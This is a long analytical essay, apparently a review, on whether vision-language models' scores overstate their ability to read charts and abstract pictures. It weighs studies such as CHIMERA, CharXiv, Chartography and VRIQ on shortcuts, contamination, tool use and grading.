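| Subject | Kind of picture | Average accuracy on altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | photo-like | 2.1 |
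| Logos on cars and shoes | photo-like | 6.1 |
| National flags | abstract | 9.3 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | abstract | 26.3 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | abstract | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | abstract | 23.7 |
| Patterned grids | abstract | 22.4 |

The models could have got a perfect score on the originals from memory, without counting. Low scores alone don't prove that they relied on memory, because they may just count badly. Their wrong answers are better evidence that they did. On the animals, 94% of the wrong answers matched the normal number of legs, whereas a model that miscounted would sometimes have answered six. On the illusions, the models scored 78.0% when the famous answer was right and 23.7% when the picture had been changed to make it wrong. Telling them to rely only on what was visible added less than two points.

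Models did poorly on both kinds of picture, and the photo-like subjects were among the worst. The comparison between kinds is rough, though, because the things to count differed in number and size. A logo on a car, for example, takes up very little of the picture. The grids show that a shortcut can come from the rest of the picture as well as from prior knowledge. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43% of the answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells instead of the cell in question.

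### Three shortcuts on Wikipedia diagrams

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tried to measure how much shortcuts add to scores on diagrams. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, set aside 1,500 for testing and ran 15 open models from seven families on those. The test set has 150 diagrams in each of ten groups, including bar charts, maps, chemistry and computer science. They chose Wikipedia because models have probably been trained on its pictures, which makes it possible to detect shortcuts.

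Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash broke down the content of each diagram into triples, each consisting of one thing, a relation and another thing. This gave every diagram three forms: the original, a plain graph of the triples, and a list of sentences. Gemini also wrote four questions per diagram, each with four options. For a pie chart of water sources around an Italian lake in 1691, they were roughly these:

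- Entity recognition: what percentage came from Bocca di Lupo?
- Relation understanding: what does the size of each segment represent?
- Knowledge grounding: what are Fiora, Vigna di Venere and Mola di Vigarello most likely to be?
- Visual reasoning: which conclusion do the data support best?

| Average accuracy of 15 models (%) | Entity recognition | Relation understanding | Knowledge grounding | Visual reasoning |
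|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| Graph | 76.1 | 84.2 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Sentences | 89.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.1 |

Chi and colleagues call the first shortcut visual memorisation. A graph is meant to contain the same facts as the diagram without the clutter, so a model that reads the diagram rather than recalling it should find the graph easier. The models instead did about 2 points better on the original diagrams, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. This evidence is weak because most of the difference comes from entity recognition, and the graphs may have left out or misstated some facts. Depending on the annotator, between 14% and 29% of the diagrams in a sample had a missing or flawed triple. Results also varied by model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better with the graph on all four tasks, while Pixtral-12B did almost 12 points worse with it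 on entity recognition.

The second is knowledge recall, in which a model gets the gist of a diagram and answers from what it already knows. Two of the researchers, Yifan Hou and Mrinmaya Sachan, examined this idea in an earlier study of diagrams. The models did worst on entity recognition, even though naming what is in a diagram should be easier than reasoning about it. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap of about 5 points to knowledge.

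But the later questions may have been easier. In the pie chart example, anyone who knows what a pie chart is can say what the size of a segment represents, and the names alone suggest places or watercourses. The team's filtering makes this more likely. They had Gemini try the questions without the diagram, and threw out a diagram if Gemini got the entity recognition question right in both of two runs. They didn't apply this rule to the other three questions, so guessable ones could stay in. Entity recognition also scores lowest of the four, by 2 points on average, when the models read sentences instead of seeing a diagram. Part of the gap comes from one odd model, BLIP-3, which scored 42.9% on entity recognition and over 72% on everything else, with identical figures for diagrams and graphs. Without it, the gap shrinks from 5.8 points to 4.0.

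The third shortcut is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. The model uses cues in the wording of the question and options to guess the answer. To measure this effect, the team ran a blank-image test on entity recognition, where they thought knowledge would help least, and estimated it at about 15 points. This is the most convincing of the three estimates because it comes from removing the picture instead of comparing different tasks. It may be too low for diagram questions in general, since the team had already removed the ones that Gemini could guess reliably. But Gemini wrote all the questions, so the cues may be peculiar to its style. In the paper's example, LLaMA-3.2-90B correctly guessed without the chart that a television channel's colour was teal, but this is weak evidence because a random guess would be right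 one time in four.

Chi and colleagues' numbers don't fully support their conclusion that the models' good results come largely from shortcuts. If the 15 points are the margin over the 25% expected from random guessing, the models scored about 40% on entity recognition without the diagram and 80.6% with it. Seeing the diagram would then account for about half of the 80.6%, and for well over half of the part above chance.

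### New questions about the same pictures

Another way to test the second view is to keep the pictures and change the questions. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from 21 benchmarks, including ChartQA, AI2D and several sets of photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question or on smaller questions about details. For the fourth, Gemini received only the image, to keep the original benchmark's wording out of the new question.

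All eleven models did worse on the new questions, and worst on the fourth kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0% and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Guessing contributed little to the original scores, so removing it cannot explain these drops. With a blank image, six open models answered only 5–9% of the original questions correctly, against 40–69% with the real image.

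The new questions were harder. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude rated the difficulty of the original questions 2.5 on average and that of the fourth kind 4.1. Gemini wrote the fourth kind, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of its answers to them.

These low blank-image scores are a problem for the general form of the second view. They also seem to conflict with the high scores that Asadi and colleagues found, but guessing can inflate some scores a lot and others hardly at all. Answer format probably explains part of the difference, because a model can guess among multiple-choice options. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Medical questions often contain a patient's history, while "What is the peak value of the orange line?" contains no clue to the answer.

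### The same chart with a different legend

A question that can't be answered without seeing the chart may still allow a shortcut within it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for such shortcuts in *LegendBench* by editing legends without changing the data. Moving the legend or reordering its entries leaves the right answer the same. But if they swap the labels of the orange and blue lines, a question about one of the labels now concerns the other line, so the answer should change.

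GPT-4.1-mini got both versions right in 61% of the cases where the edit didn't change the correct answer, but adapted correctly in only 31% of the cases where it did. The newer GPT-5.6-sol scored 77% and 80%, so it doesn't show this weakness. Qwen3.5-27B sometimes gave a series' position in the legend when asked for its rank in the chart. It was right 58% of the time if the two matched and 30% if they didn't, and 36% of its answers in the second case gave the legend position. Many real charts list their series in the order in which the lines end, so answering from the legend would look like chart reading on an ordinary benchmark.

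Zhang, Tang and colleagues also asked about each step separately: reading the legend, finding the matching line, reading off the value and drawing the conclusion. GPT-5.6-sol answered 83.8% of the single questions correctly, but got every question right in only 52.4% of the chains. They take the gap as a sign that a model can reach the right answer despite failing a step. Some of the gap is expected, though, because a single error fails the whole chain. The model scored 91%, 84%, 78% and 74% on the four steps, and if errors at those rates were independent, it would get all four steps right in only 45% of chains.

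### Differences that guessing can't explain

Differences between kinds of picture remain once guessing is under control, so guessable questions don't fully explain the scores. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, for example, higher resolution helped far more on text and charts than on general questions, and resolution doesn't make a question easier to guess.

Singla and colleagues' results contain a similar pattern. The table gives scores on their fourth kind of question, which the six open models they tested answered correctly only 2–4% of the time without the image. The first group is mostly charts, tables and diagrams, and the second is mostly photographs of places and objects.

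| Model | Charts and graphics, 120 images (%) | Spatial relations and scenes, 94 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 66.7 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.7 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 6.7 | 14.9 |
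| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The top seven models did better on charts than on scenes, and the bottom four did worse. Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B are about the same size and score about the same when guessing without the image, at 3.9% and 3.7%. With the image, they are 20 points apart on scenes and 67.5 points apart on charts. Comparing them on photographs would identify the better model but greatly underestimate its lead on charts.

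Singla and colleagues didn't design their groups for this comparison, and their chart and scene questions differ in more than the picture. A chart question may ask for a sum of printed numbers, while a scene question may ask for an unlabeled distance. To measure how much the picture itself contributes, researchers have to keep the task the same, as VRIQ tries to do.

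## The view that the gap is closing, tested on charts

The third view holds that training on millions of charts has largely closed the gap. If so, a model that does well on photographs today should also do well on charts. Charts are a good test of this because the scores go back several years and because developers have probably trained more on charts than on flowcharts or wiring diagrams. If a gap remains on charts, it has probably not closed on those diagrams either.

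### Two years of rising scores

LLaVA-1.5 had scored below 20% on ChartQA. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation largely solved the benchmark and that leading models now score around 90%. ChartQA is therefore saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

Wang, Xia and colleagues built a harder test, CharXiv, in 2024. They used a vision encoder to find figures that resembled charts in scientific preprints from eight subjects. Graduate students then looked at ten figures at a time and picked a chart that looked different from the ones they already had, which gave 2,323 charts. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions about things like labels and axis ticks, and one reasoning question, such as which country's searches for cough and fever bounced back shortly after April.

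In June 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly, and people answered 80.5%. The gap was largest on questions whose answers were numbers not necessarily printed in the chart, where GPT-4o scored 34.5% and people 83.4%. GPT-4o scored 10.8% when guessing without the charts, so guessing can't explain much of the later rise.

The later scores in the table come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic reported the scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the Mythos Preview card, and published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 in June. "With tools" means the model could crop the picture and run code on it.

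| CharXiv reasoning questions | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1 | 93.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| People (2024) | 80.5 | – |

Part of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview probably comes from a change in grading. Anthropic had started including a model's reasoning in the text it sends to the grading model, which noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's CharXiv score but hardly affected the other models' scores. The human score isn't a ceiling, since Wang and colleagues suspect that grading errors or participants' mistakes lowered it.

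Even so, the rise is large, and other companies' models show a similar one. Anthropic's cards for later models don't report CharXiv scores, but Mercor, a company that sells AI developers data made by human experts, lists GPT-5.5 at 94.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 94.1%. The small Muse Glimmer 30B, at 78.8%, is also close to the human score from 2024.

### What made ChartQA easy

ChartQA's charts came from four websites, and Wang and colleagues found little visual variety within each site. A model that has learned where one publisher puts its legend can use that on the publisher's other charts. The dataset contains bar, line and pie charts, and most questions take one or two steps to answer.

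Many charts of this kind print the value next to each bar. A model can then answer a question about a bar by reading the printed number, such as 43, without judging the bar's height against the axis. Garre and colleagues point to ChartBench, a 2023 benchmark on which models did much worse when the values were not printed.

Developers could also train on ChartQA's own training questions, which resemble the test questions. Wang and colleagues ran a stress test to see how much this mattered. They took 174 questions from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA and made two altered sets, one with the same charts but new questions written by hand, and one with the same types of question but charts of similar complexity from scientific papers. They then tested several proprietary models and seven open models that had trained on DVQA and ChartQA.

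Most of the open models did much worse on both altered sets, while the proprietary models scored about the same as before. SPHINX V2 had the largest drop, falling 34.5 points from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions. Those questions were about the same charts, so much of its original score must have depended on how the old questions were worded.

Many open models had beaten proprietary ones on the 174 original questions, but on CharXiv the best open model scored 18 points below GPT-4o. Someone who chose a model by its score on the older chart tests could have picked the wrong one, even for reading charts.

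Models also did worse on figures made up of several charts. When a figure had six or more subplots, accuracy on the descriptive questions dropped by 30–50% for open models and by 10–30% for proprietary ones, though the reasoning scores showed no clear link to the number of subplots. Wang and colleagues suggest that the descriptive scores dropped because the open models had trained on DVQA and ChartQA, which contain no such figures. If they are right, chart training helped mostly with charts like those in the training data.

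### Tests with more varied charts

ChartQAPro has 1,341 charts, including infographics and dashboards, and 1,948 questions. Some questions are hypothetical, some continue a conversation, and some can't be answered from the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.8% on it, although models of its generation had largely solved ChartQA.

Progress since then has been slow. On ChartQAPro, Anthropic reports 71.2% for Mythos Preview and 71.6% for Mythos 5, both without tools. Tools, including cropping, raise Mythos 5's score only to 72.9%. If the model were failing because it couldn't make out the charts, cropping should have helped more. The remaining errors may come from disputable reference answers, or from fixed marking rules that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Garre and colleagues blame errors in the answer keys for many of the remaining misses on older chart benchmarks, but they don't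 count those errors. A score of about 72% might be close to the highest that ChartQAPro allows, or it might reflect a real weakness, and no published check has settled which.

ChartMuseum separates two skills that ChartQA mixes. A model can answer some of its 1,162 questions about 928 charts from the text in the chart, while others require visual reasoning, such as comparing unlabelled marks or following a line. When it came out in 2025, models scored about 90% on the textual questions and much lower on the visual ones, and the best overall score was around 63%. Mythos Preview has since reached 80.7% without tools, and Mythos 5 has reached 85.9% without tools and 93.2% with them. A rise that large must include many of the visual questions, because scores on the textual ones had little room to improve. This is better evidence that the gap is closing than any ChartQA result.

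Even ordinary charts can still be difficult when the task is stricter. In ParseBench, models must turn the bar, line and pie charts in financial documents into tables, and a value counts as correct by default only if it is within 1% of the true value. The best score Garre and colleagues list is 65%. Recovering every value in a chart is harder than answering one question about it, and a 5% tolerance counts many small misreadings as correct.

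### New questions for CharXiv

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions and answers can end up in the training data. Wang and colleagues published the answers for 1,000 of CharXiv's charts and kept those for the other 1,323 private. Anthropic's scores are based on the 1,000 charts with published answers.

Mercor has extended CharXiv with a held-out set of new test items that it keeps private. The table compares scores on both versions and also includes scores on Chartography, a test of specialised charts that Garre and colleagues published in July 2026.

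| Model | CharXiv, original (%) | CharXiv, Mercor's version (%) | Chartography, without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 82.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.1 | 82.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 82.9 | 45.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 86.4 | 24.4 |

The four models with both CharXiv scores lost between 9 and 12 points. The obvious suspicion is contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training. But memory would have to do a lot of work to explain the drop. Suppose GPT-5.5 had memorised a share m of the original answers and got 82.7% of the rest right, as it did on the new items. Then

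m + (1 − m) × 0.827 = 0.946,

which gives m = 0.69. It would have had to memorise more than two thirds of the answers. A smaller share would be enough if it had mainly memorised the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but there is no obvious reason why it should have.

Anthropic tested for contamination more directly. It searched its training data for CharXiv items with distinctive answers and found most of the question-and-answer pairs, despite a filter that removes the benchmark's images. It then altered 100 items by hand to change the right answer but keep the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memorised answers should do worse on the altered items, but Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on them.

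With 100 items, this test could miss an effect of a few points, but a drop of 10 points would probably have shown up. The test also doesn't settle whether having already seen the charts helps, since many of the altered items reuse them. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its score is sound, as Mercor does in showing that developers need new data.

The new items may be harder, and some may contain errors. If GPT-5.5 got 94.6% of the sound items right and every faulty one wrong, about one item in eight would need to be faulty to bring its score down to 82.7%, which is a high rate but not an impossible one.

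Tool use could also have contributed to the drop. Mercor doesn't say whether the models had tools. Tools add 5 to 7 points to the CharXiv scores of Anthropic's two Mythos models, so if the original scores were with tools and the new ones without, that would account for about half of the drop.

Harder items and different settings seem more likely than memorisation to explain the drop, partly because three OpenAI models and an Alibaba model ended up within 0.2 points of each other. Models that had memorised different amounts should have dropped by different amounts. Mercor hasn't explained how it made the new items, so this remains a guess. Still, 83% is a safer estimate than 94% of how often a model will be right about a new scientific chart.

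### One hundred charts from professional practice

The Chartography column in the table looks very different. Garre and colleagues work for Surge AI, which also sells data to AI developers. For Chartography, they asked clinicians, engineers, scientists and financial professionals to pick or draw a chart from their field and write a question like those they answer at work. Three other experts checked each task.

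The 100 tasks include survival curves from medical trials, candlestick charts of share prices, contour maps, three-dimensional surfaces and Sankey diagrams, where the width of a band shows the size of a flow. The answer has to follow from the chart and what a specialist would already know.

The expert who wrote a task also decided how precise the answer had to be. A contour map of wind speeds might support an answer anywhere from 140 to 150 miles per hour, while a growth chart with fine gridlines supports a much narrower range. Of the 100 answers, 51 have such a range, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are categories, such as a set of compass directions. A question with several parts counts as correct only if every part is right.

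Each model tried every task 20 times without tools. At launch in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 45.0%, and Mistral Large 3 lowest, at 9.0%. Longer reasoning raised scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median gain was only 4.5 points. Garre and colleagues noticed that models reasoning for longer often built on an early misreading instead of rechecking the image. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it.

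The scores are low partly because Garre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it. How much this lowers the scores depends on how many models they used, which they don't report. A model that can solve 70% of the candidate tasks would score 0% on the remaining tasks if it were the only one used for screening. If five such models did the screening and failed independently of each other, 83% of the tasks would remain and each model would score 64% on them. A first score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that models get most professional charts wrong. Garre and colleagues also give no human score, so it isn't clear how often a specialist's answers would fall within the accepted ranges.

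The published margins of error, about one point either way, are misleading too. Even 2,000 separate questions would give wider margins, so these must measure how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same 100 tasks. By a rough calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's score could easily differ by 8 points on another 100 tasks of the same kind.

Still, the comparison with CharXiv is informative because it involves the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest original CharXiv score of the four in the table but the highest Chartography score, by 14 points. Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first on Mercor's questions and last on Chartography. The original CharXiv scores differ by only 2.5 points, and with 1,000 questions each has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so they can hardly rank these models. A saturated chart benchmark, like a photograph benchmark, can't show which model to pick for harder charts.

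### Sizing a stone apron

One task is about riprap, the loose stone that engineers lay where a pipe discharges to prevent erosion. The chart has a curve for each pipe diameter, which gives the length of the stone apron needed for a given flow. The task is to find the minimum width of the apron at its downstream end for a 48-inch pipe and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second.

1. Find the curve for 48 inches. It starts at a higher flow than 73, so there is no point on it to read.
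2. Apply the professional rule for this case, which is to use the lowest value on the curve. This gives a length of 26 feet.
3. Add the pipe's diameter, 48 inches or 4 feet, to get the width: 4 + 26 = 30 feet.

The accepted range is 29 to 31 feet. According to Garre and colleagues, every model missed the rule in step 2. One model took the length to be about 32 feet and added three times the diameter instead of the diameter once, which gave 12 + 32 = 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have put its answer outside the range, since correcting only the formula gives 36 feet and correcting only the length gives 38.

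Garre and colleagues attribute the 32 feet to extending the curve beyond its plotted range. But the curve's lowest value is presumably at its lowest flow, so extending it to an even lower flow should give less than 26 feet. The model probably misread the curve as well.

This task depends on a convention that most people don't know, but another needs hardly any special knowledge. The task is to read the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile to the nearest half centimetre, and answers from 100 to 101 cm are accepted. One leading model followed the right curve but answered 101.5, just outside that range. Under ChartQA's 5% rule, any answer from about 96 to 106 cm would pass, so even a model that followed the 25th-percentile curve by mistake would probably pass.

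The accuracy of the answer key matters more when the accepted ranges are this narrow. The paper gives the answer as 101.0 cm, and Surge AI's launch post gives it as 100.5 cm. Both are within the accepted range, but they differ by 0.5 cm, the same amount by which the model's answer missed that range.

### From 45% to above 70%

The best score on Surge AI's *Chartography* rose quickly after the benchmark's launch. The current leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%, all without tools. This rise strongly supports the view that the gap is closing, because the benchmark was designed to make such progress difficult.

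The rise may overstate the improvement in chart reading. Garre and colleagues kept tasks because the models used for screening had failed them, which puts those models at a disadvantage that newer models don't share. The tasks and answers have also been public since July 2026, so later models may have trained on them.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Claude Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, before the release, yet it scored 46.2%, 11 points above its predecessor, Fable 5. The best check on the models that scored above 70% would be to test them on a private set of similar tasks.

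Most models haven't made this jump. Only four of the 42 leaderboard entries score above 50%. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model than GPT-6 Astra, scores 29.1%, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Luna. Muse Glimmer 30B, which came close to the human score on CharXiv, scores 17.2% here. The claim that "AI" now solves 70% of these tasks would therefore mislead a user who runs a cheaper model.

### What cropping and code add

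Tools make a bigger difference than several months of progress. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 29.6% on Chartography without tools and 83.0% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September.

| Chartography | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 |
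| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 |

With tools, even Opus 4.8 scored higher than the best model on the leaderboard does without them. These are Anthropic's own measurements. Surge AI's are a few points higher for some models and lower for others, but the differences are small next to a gain of more than 40 points. It lists Opus 5 at 27.3% and Fable 5.1 at 46.2%.

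The tools are a cropping function and a workspace that contains the image file and standard software libraries. The median chart in Chartography is 990 pixels wide, so a model whose visual tokens are each 28 pixels wide has about 35 tokens across the chart. If the model crops a strip 250 pixels wide and enlarges it fourfold, it has about the same number of tokens for a quarter of the width, and each covers only 7 pixels of the original. A thin line or small label then spans more tokens, although the enlargement adds no information.

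Code lets the model measure instead of estimating. Take the growth chart, with made-up pixel positions. A program finds that the gridline for 100 cm is in pixel row 420, counted from the top, and the one for 105 cm in row 370. The 50th-percentile curve crosses the line for age four in row 412. The height is then

100 + 5 × (420 − 412) / (420 − 370) = 100.8 cm,

which rounds to 101.0. One pixel corresponds to 0.1 cm, far finer than the half centimetre that the question asks for. The model still has to pick the right curve, and for the riprap task it still has to know the rule. A crop doesn't supply that knowledge, so the size of the gain suggests that imprecise reading caused most of the failures without tools.

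Anthropic also found that tools often cost less than longer reasoning. On Chartography, Opus 5 scored much higher with tools at the same or lower cost.

Tools help much less on the older tests, adding 4.6 points to Mythos 5's score on CharXiv and 7.3 on ChartMuseum. Its scores without tools were already high, and many CharXiv answers are words or numbers printed in the chart, which the model can read without measuring anything.

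Which score matters depends on how someone will use the model. If a company runs thousands of charts through a model and gives it one look at each, 29.6% is the relevant figure for Opus 5 on charts like these. If an engineer works with an agent that can open the file and run code, 83.0% is closer. A comparison between charts and photographs has to use the same conditions for both. The photograph scores in NaturalBench, for example, come from models that answered directly from the picture, so they are not comparable with a chart score that a model reached by measuring pixels.

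## Whether accuracy falls when the task stays and the picture changes

The most direct way to test whether photographs inflate models' scores is to keep the task the same and change only the pictures. People need to take both versions too, since the drawn version may be harder for everyone. If people lost 5 points on the drawings and a model lost 30, something about the model would have to explain the other 25.

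### Five kinds of puzzle in two versions

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) compares accuracy on abstract and natural pictures, using 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles like those in IQ tests. The puzzles fall into five categories: visualizing objects in 3D, rotating a figure, filling the empty cell of a grid, finding the odd one out and continuing a sequence. Each category has an abstract version with shapes and patterns (788 puzzles in all) and a natural version with real objects and scenes (603). Two people solved each puzzle independently, and it stayed in the set only if they agreed on a single right answer.

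The team tested 21 models. Twenty volunteers also answered a sample of 300 puzzles, with two people on each puzzle. The scores in the table are averages over the five categories, and the last column is the error rate on abstract puzzles divided by the error rate on natural ones.

| | Abstract (%) | Natural (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 older or smaller models | 26.8 | 41.3 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
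| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3 | 78.2 | 36.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 76.6 | 29.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9 | 67.0 | −3.9 | 0.9 |
| People | 90.3 | 97.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 |

All 17 older or smaller models did better on the natural puzzles than on the abstract ones. Their 26.8% accuracy on the abstract puzzles is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After a correction for guessing, their accuracy is about 2% on the abstract puzzles and 22% on the natural ones.

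In percentage points, the gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are four to five times the human gap. This is the best support so far for the view that scores on photographs overstate models' ability. But people scored close to 100% on both versions, which left little room for a gap in points. They made 29 errors in 300 answers on the abstract puzzles and 7 in 300 on the natural ones, about four times as many. The switch to abstract puzzles therefore raised people's error rate by a larger factor than any model's. The abstract puzzles may just be harder, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the models' gap comes from that.

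### The model that did better on abstract puzzles

GPT-5.6 Sol has no advantage on natural puzzles, and the reason lies in one category.

| Abstract / natural (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualization | 35.2 / 55.0 | 23.8 / 50.5 | 44.8 / 55.0 | 85.0 / 96.7 |
| Figure rotation | 55.1 / 80.4 | 76.8 / 74.2 | 84.8 / 35.1 | 93.3 / 98.3 |
| Grids | 60.3 / 89.7 | 46.1 / 86.3 | 80.1 / 80.1 | 88.3 / 96.7 |
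| Odd one out | 30.2 / 96.0 | 60.4 / 89.9 | 65.1 / 79.9 | 91.7 / 98.3 |
| Sequences | 25.6 / 70.0 | 27.8 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 85.0 | 93.3 / 98.3 |

Sol solved 84.8% of the abstract rotation puzzles but only 35.1% of the natural ones. Without that category, its averages are

abstract: (44.8 + 80.1 + 65.1 + 79.7) / 4 = 67.4%
natural: (55.0 + 80.1 + 79.9 + 85.0) / 4 = 75.0%

That is a gap of 7.6 points in favour of natural puzzles, almost the same as the human gap of 7.9 points on those four categories. The gaps for Gemini and Opus grow to about 40 and 38 points.

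Dropping a category because its result looks odd is a risky way to analyse data, so these figures don't replace the full averages. They do show that Sol isn't better on abstract images in general. Sol's reversal of 3.9 points is also within the margin of error, which is about 5 points either way for each model's gap, by a rough calculation from the numbers of puzzles.

Six models, five of them from OpenAI, scored exactly 40.2% (39 out of 97) on the natural rotation puzzles, and it isn't clear why they did so poorly. The identical scores could be a coincidence, or the models may share a bias, such as favouring one answer position when they can't detect the rotation. The puzzles are solvable, since people scored 98.3% and OpenAI's older o3 reached 91.8% when it could rotate the pictures with code.

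The test settings may explain another part of the difference between Sol and the other two models. Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle, while the standard limit for the other commercial models was 1,024. If that limit included hidden reasoning, it could have cut the other models off on puzzles that need a long search for the rule, and abstract puzzles may need a longer search. Running all three models with the same limit would show whether the limit contributed to the difference.

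### Same category, different puzzle

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues matched the natural and abstract versions by category, not puzzle by puzzle, and they warn against reading the scores as a controlled comparison of pairs. The puzzles can differ in whether knowledge of the world helps. One natural sequence shows frog eggs, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the options are frog eggs, an adult frog, a fish and a lizard. Anyone who knows how frogs grow can answer it. Such knowledge doesn't help with one abstract grid, where the solver has to discover that circles which are black in both of the first two columns disappear in the third.

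The category scores fit this explanation. For the 17 older or smaller models, natural images raised scores by 17 to 19 points on grids, odd-one-out puzzles and sequences, where knowledge of objects can help. They raised scores by only about 9 points on figure rotation and 3D visualization, where that knowledge should help less.

An older experiment, reported in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2024), shows the same ideas in different kinds of picture. It uses Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six pictures and must state the rule that separates them. The classic problems are line drawings with rules such as "one line" against "two lines". Existing photograph versions use everyday rules, such as whether someone is swinging a tennis racket. The team also built 60 new problems that express the classic rules in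 photographs.

| Rules | Pictures | Solved by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | photographs (Bongard-OpenWorld) | 40 of 100 |
| Everyday | photographs (Bongard HOI) | 35 of 100 |
| Classic | drawings | 17 of 100 |
| Classic | photographs | 5 of 60 |

GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems that showed the classic rules in drawings and 8.3% of those that showed them in photographs, the opposite of what we would expect if photographs made problems easy. Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness lies in the abstract concepts. The result depends on the method, however. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet first described each picture separately, it solved 19 of the 100 drawn problems and 13 of the 60 photographed ones, about the same rate.

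This experiment is limited because the photographed set doesn't cover all 100 drawn problems, and a rule like "one line" can be hard to spot in a cluttered photograph. People solved only 65% of the photographed problems. The models are also from 2024. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) expanded the idea to 5,400 problems with generated, realistic images, and again found that models struggled with fine-grained concepts. Still, these results make it likely that some of the natural-image advantage in VRIQ comes from familiar subject matter.

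VRIQ has two other, less serious weaknesses. Models from OpenAI and Google generated some of the natural images, which might help models from the same companies. But Claude Opus 5, from neither company, scored almost as high on the natural puzzles as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also adapted some abstract puzzles from public exam materials, so models may have seen similar ones in training. That would raise the abstract scores and make the gap look smaller, so it can't explain why most models did worse on the abstract puzzles. Seeing similar puzzles could have helped Sol in some categories, but not in figure rotation, because the team generated those puzzles with its own code.

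The more basic limit is that the puzzles aren't charts. Labels, axes and a legend usually explain what the marks in a bar chart mean, while an abstract puzzle requires the solver to find an unstated rule. A model could be poor at finding such rules and still read charts well.

### Tools widened the gap

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested o3 with and without tools to crop, zoom, rotate and run code on the pictures. With tools, its average accuracy rose from 33.8% to 50.4% on abstract puzzles and from 55.8% to 82.7% on natural ones, so the gap grew from 22 to 32 points.

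Nearly all of the growth in the gap came from the two spatial categories. On natural puzzles, tools raised o3's accuracy from 40.2% to 91.8% on figure rotation and from 48.6% to 96.4% on 3D visualization, about the human level. On the abstract versions, its accuracy in these categories rose only to 68.2% and 35.2%. In the other three categories combined, the gap shrank slightly, from 29 to about 26 points.

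Code can measure a curve on one of Chartography's charts, but an abstract puzzle contains less that code can measure. o3 worked on one abstract grid for almost six minutes, cropping the picture 13 times and running a circle detector eight times. It still miscounted the circles and never found the rule.

The test shows that a natural-image advantage can grow when a model has tools, so a comparison without tools may understate how large the advantage can get. We can't tell from the test which part of the tool helped, because tools also gave the model more computation.

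### Animals redrawn as letters and outlines

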